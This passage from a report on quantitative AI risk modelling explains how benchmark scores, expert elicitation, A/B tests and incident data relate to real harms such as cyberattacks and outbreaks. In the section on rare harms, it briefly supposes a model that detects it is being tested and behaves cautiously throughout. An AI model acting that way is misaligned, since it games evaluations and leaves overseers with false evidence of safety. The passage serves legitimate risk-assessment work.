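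The analyst also needs a prior, meaning a view of what such safeguards do to harm before any score comes in. Suppose the prior for $h$ centres on zero with a standard deviation of 0.75. About two thirds of safeguards would then multiply harm by something between 0.47 and 2.1. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood function and gives

$$h \mid x \sim N(0.5x,\ 0.6^2).$$

The slope of 0.5 is the fraction of a change in the score that the analyst expects to see in harm, and the spread of 0.6 reflects how far off that expectation could be. All of these numbers are assumptions. An analyst who thinks most safeguards help would centre the prior below zero and get a more favourable answer.

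### A safeguard that halves the score

With $x = -0.693$, the change in log harm centres on −0.347. The central estimate is therefore that harm falls to $e^{-0.347} = 0.71$ of its old level, a cut of about 30 percent, with a 95 percent range from 0.22 to 2.3 times the old level. The chance that harm did not fall is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $0.347/0.6 = 0.58$, which is 28 percent. To bring that chance down to 10 percent, the score would have to fall by about 78 percent.

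In the cybercrime example, the expected loss was $10 million a year, and an analyst who halved the success rate reported $5 million. This calculation gives a central estimate of $7.1 million, with a range from $2.2 million to $23 million. The average is $8.5 million, because the high losses lie much further from the central estimate than the low ones. A risk model that reports expected loss should therefore credit the safeguard with a cut of about 15 percent, rather than the 30 percent suggested by the central estimate. With these numbers, the score has to fall by about 30 percent before the expected loss falls at all.

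A surrogate can fail in three ways. It may capture only some of the causes of harm, or a confounder may have inflated the old correlation, and either one makes the slope less than one. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out, halving a toxicity score need not halve actual harm. Third, interventions with the same effect on the score may have different side effects, which makes the spread wide.

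The spread already accounts for part of the third failure, in which the score improves and harm rises. But under a normal distribution, the chance of this failure shrinks toward zero as the score improves, and the drug trials are a reason to doubt that. The drugs in CAST had removed at least 80 percent of each patient's extra heartbeats, yet they multiplied the death rate by 2.4. With a slope of 0.5 and a spread of 0.6, an analyst would have put the chance of no benefit at 9 percent and the chance of an increase in deaths that large at about 1 in 370. The same slope and spread fit the results of Google's accidental penalty much better. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent while signs of them rose to 1.26 times the old level, well inside the predicted range of 0.19 to 2.0 times.

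One remedy is to add a hidden harmful route to the risk model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the safeguard roughly doubles harm regardless of how the score changes, with the same spread of 0.6. The last column of the table includes this possibility.

| Fall in the score | Central estimate of harm (old level = 1) | 95% range | Chance that harm did not fall | Same chance with a possible hidden route |
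|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.27–2.8 | 41% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.22–2.3 | 28% | 34% |
| 78% | 0.47 | 0.14–1.5 | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.10–1.0 | 3% | 11% |

With the hidden route, no improvement in the score can bring the chance below about 9 percent, and the score must fall by 93 percent to bring it to 10 percent. A result like CAST's becomes a 1 in 24 event. But CAST is famous because its result was so bad, so an analyst who sets the spread to cover every famous failure will probably make it too wide for ordinary safeguards.

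### How experts supply the link

Current risk models mostly link benchmark scores to harm by asking experts how harm would change at a given score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They studied one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group that has already tricked its way into a large company's systems has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step without AI at 25 percent.

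The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle's difficulty rating is the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. Their average estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 percent for a model that had mastered the benchmark.

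The estimates came from only five experts, because two others had left early and the researchers had dropped two more who misread the question. For a puzzle that had taken humans about four hours, a group of three settled on 55 to 60 percent and a group of two on 33 percent. The larger group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model this good would help them a lot. The smaller group thought that real malware work is messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups had the same scores, and Murray and colleagues suggest that disagreement over what scores mean may be a larger source of uncertainty about AI risk than a lack of measurements.

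*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. It estimates the annual losses in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor at five levels of benchmark performance, then discussed and revised their answers. A computer repeatedly drew one value for each factor from a single expert's ranges and multiplied the values to get a distribution of annual losses.

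The experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement on quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probabilities can't exceed 1, which may explain part of the difference. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of performance.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower than the human experts' estimates. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large as the model's. Seven of the nine scenarios showed more risk with the AI models of 2025 than without them, but the researchers advise against using their exact numbers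 for decisions.

These estimates describe attackers who have full use of a model's abilities, so they link capability to harm across models. They don't show how harm changes when a developer adds a safeguard and the score falls, as in the worked example. Some steps, such as deceiving employees, also had no suitable benchmark, so the researchers used hacking puzzles for those too. An expert can still answer the question, but the score is then weak evidence about the step.

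A score stops informing the risk estimate once every new model gets nearly full marks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, dropped Cybench because the best models already solved about 93 percent of it. Their main indicator is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two models released in April 2026 completed it, one in 2 of 10 attempts and the other in 6 of 10. For 2 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty about how the simulation relates to real companies. The researchers set most of the other values in their risk model themselves and call them illustrative. Their proposed safety threshold applies as soon as a model can be shown to complete the whole attack at all, regardless of the dollar figures. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin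 to set a number.

### From laboratory uplift to outbreaks

For biology, forecasters have estimated a later step in the chain. Parry and colleagues asked a panel for the probability that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that AI had not helped beginners complete the core tasks of the laboratory trial, the median fell to 0.2 percent.

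The forecasters then imagined that a repeat of the trial in 2026 found a fivefold uplift, with 25 percent of the AI group completing the core tasks and 5 percent of the others. Their median for a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, slightly more than double. On the logarithmic scale this implies a slope of

$$\frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{\ln 5} \approx 0.53.$$

If half of the AI group succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3 percent, which implies a slope of about 0.64. Both slopes are close to the 0.5 in the worked example, but they are judgements about an event that nobody in the survey could check. The forecasters also disagreed widely about the starting level. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more.

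The slope applies to a result from a laboratory trial, which is closer to an outbreak than a benchmark score is. If beginners' success rose with a slope of 0.5 for each doubling of the score, and outbreak risk rose with success at a slope of 0.5, the slope from score to outbreak risk would be only 0.25, with uncertainty from both steps.

### Learning the link from past changes

A developer with enough outcome data can estimate the slope and spread instead of assuming them. Suppose that in a record of past changes, the log score had a standard deviation of 0.9, log harm had a standard deviation of 0.75, and their correlation was 0.6. The slope would be $0.6 \times 0.75/0.9 = 0.5$ and the spread $0.75\sqrt{1-0.6^2} = 0.6$, as in the worked example. Schultzberg shows how to build and use such a record for ordinary AI products, but none exists for serious harms.

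The record of past product changes tests trial-level surrogacy, with each change treated like one drug trial. Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy is independent of Prentice's criterion. A score can meet the criterion perfectly within every change without predicting which changes help users, or fail it within every change and still predict their effects exactly.

The company uses the record to set a decision rule. It ships a change if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10 percent, rejects it if the chance that it helps is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs an A/B test. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support chatbot, each extra point on the score predicts an increase of about 0.093 points in the share of customers' problems solved, and the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.22. The company therefore ships changes that raise the score by at least 2.94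 points and rejects those that lower it by at least 3.02. Although the score explains 60 percent of the variation in true effects, the company can ship 14 percent of changes and reject 6 percent without a test, and must still test the other 80 percent.

The company gets that 60 percent only after subtracting measurement noise. Without the subtraction, the figure would be 24 percent. The subtraction assumes that the errors in the two measured effects are independent. If the errors are positively correlated, as they can be when a company calculates the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, the estimate will be too high, which is the dangerous direction. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the estimate was 98 percent instead of 60 percent.

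The subtraction also doesn't remove the bias of an automatic judge that favours one version. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points worse at recognising good answers from the new version makes a real gain of 2.0 points look like a loss of 0.25. Asking people to label a sample of answers from both versions would reveal this bias.

The record must also contain changes of the same kind as the next one. Schultzberg constructs two kinds of change, and within each kind the score doesn't predict users' results. One kind usually lowers both the score and users' results, and the other raises both. Pooling them gives an R-squared of 0.81, which comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds. In a simulation with one well-predicted and one badly predicted kind of change, a rule was meant to limit mistakes to 5 percent of shipped changes. When the company applied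 it to the badly predicted kind, 10.6 percent of shipped changes were mistakes.

In Schultzberg's test on the 183 Upworthy headline changes, an AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The effects on ratings and clicks were both measured precisely enough that noise would have hidden only about a third of a true relation. Even after correcting for noise, the R-squared was 0.023. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it shipped nothing. The weak relation isn't surprising, because a clear headline isn't necessarily one that people click.

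Schultzberg also simulated a company that had stopped measuring users' results for the changes it shipped. At some point, changes that greatly raised the score stopped helping users or began harming them. About 31 percent of the changes the company shipped then failed to help, although the promised limit was 10 percent. The A/B tests still running revealed the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations. When the company also tested a random 40 percent of the changes it shipped, it found the problem in 96 percent of simulations. These audits don't delay a release, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

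### When the harm is rare

For most catastrophic harms a developer can observe neither outcomes nor, in many cases, a single failure on the test. A clean result then means little. In Kaur's example of 520 clean prompts, where the model's rate of harmful replies is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77,$$

where 1 would mean no evidence at all. The same formula gives the number of clean prompts that a developer would need.

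| Two candidate rates of harmful replies | Clean prompts that halve the odds of the higher rate | Clean prompts that cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or 1 in 200 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 | about 1,400 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 200,000 | about 139,000 | about 460,000 |

If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, finding no failures won't halve the odds of the higher failure rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Developers don't know whether the failure rate on the worst biological or chemical requests is that low.

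Seeing a harmful reply can shift the odds more than a clean result does. One harmful reply among the 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. But if the candidate rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a single harmful reply favours the lower rate, because the analyst would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower.

Improving a test is more useful than lengthening it. Suppose a skilled attack succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1 in 1,000 rate. An attack that succeeds against 90 percent of both groups does not help tell them apart. All of these figures assume independent trials. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves cautiously throughout, 520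 clean replies may provide little more evidence than one.

Even if an analyst knew for certain that a safeguard had halved the rate of harmful replies, there would still be a 28 percent chance that harm had not fallen, as at the start of the worked example.

### What incident reports can correct

Reports of real attacks, fraud and accidents are the only direct evidence on many outcomes. A few observed outcomes can in principle correct a biased surrogate. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* describes one method for medicine. Researchers average a model's predictions for all patients, then add the average error among the few patients whose outcomes they observed. A bank could do the same with a program that flags AI-assisted fraud. For example, the program might flag 3 percent of all payments, including 30 in a random sample of 1,000.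 If investigators check the sample and find that only 20 of the 1,000 payments were fraudulent, the bank should lower its estimate of the fraud rate from 3 to about 2 percent.

The correction works because the investigators chose payments at random. Incident reports are not a random sample, because victims hide some attacks and never notice others. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. The figures differ in scope, and the larger one includes spending on defence, but treating the reported losses as the total would badly underestimate the harm.

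*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes further problems. Reports often record that an incident happened but not which tools the attackers used, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find them. Estimates of damage for the same kind of incident vary widely between sources. As more attackers use AI, it also gets harder to measure how well they would do without it, so Jackson and colleagues think uplift studies with recruited participants may be the only way to get a baseline.

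Incident data are most useful for checking the level of a common harm. Suppose a risk model predicts that AI has tripled losses from email fraud, but a large group of banks sees a rise of 10 percent. The model is probably wrong, even if the banks miss many cases, as long as they miss about the same share each year. The same data are much less useful for judging a particular safeguard. Losses might fall after its release because the safeguard worked, because banks improved their own checks, or because criminals moved to another AI model.

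A record without catastrophes provides almost no evidence about how likely they are. For example, the forecasters' two figures for a large outbreak are 0.3 and 0.7 percent a year. A year without an outbreak multiplies the odds of the higher figure by $0.993/0.997$, or 0.996, and ten such years multiply them by 0.96. One outbreak would multiply them by 2.3, but a risk model should be useful before an outbreak happens.

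### Practical rules for the analyst

Before looking at the score, modelers should list the off-pathway routes by which the intervention could change harm. For example, if the intervention is a filter that refuses dangerous biology questions, attackers could switch to an open model without a filter, split one dangerous question into several harmless ones, or learn from the refusals which details matter. Each route needs its own branch in the risk model, with a probability and an effect on harm, like the hidden route in the table. Some routes are easy to monitor. Early trials showed torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure years before its effect on deaths was known.

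Before estimating the link between score and outcome, an analyst should state which class of interventions it covers. Evidence about filters added to a finished model may not apply to a retrained model, especially if the training rewarded a better score on the same test. For a new class, the analyst can lower the slope towards zero and widen the spread until outcome data arrive. Reporting results for several slopes also lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the slope.

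A risk model should keep a wide spread, which should not shrink just because the model has many parts. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and an analyst infers the success rate of each from the same benchmark, with an error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total error is $0.3\sqrt{5} = 0.67$. If the benchmark causes the same error at every step, the total is 1.5. The 95 percent range then extends to a factor of 19 in each direction instead of about 4. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, as Murray and colleagues did, preserves some of this shared error, but not the part that all the experts have in common.

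Outcome studies are worth funding where they would change a decision. Suppose researchers test the safeguard from the worked example on people and record about a dozen successes in each group at a stand-in for the dangerous task, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 in the log ratio. If they find that the safeguard halved success, the chance that it did not reduce harm falls from 28 to about 4 percent. If they find no difference, that chance rises to 37 percent. This calculation treats success at the stand-in task as equivalent to harm, so the real gain in certainty would be smaller. The laboratory trial with beginners, in which nine people finished the core tasks, had a standard error of about 0.6. An easier task would have produced more successes and a more precise estimate, but it would have been less like a real attack.
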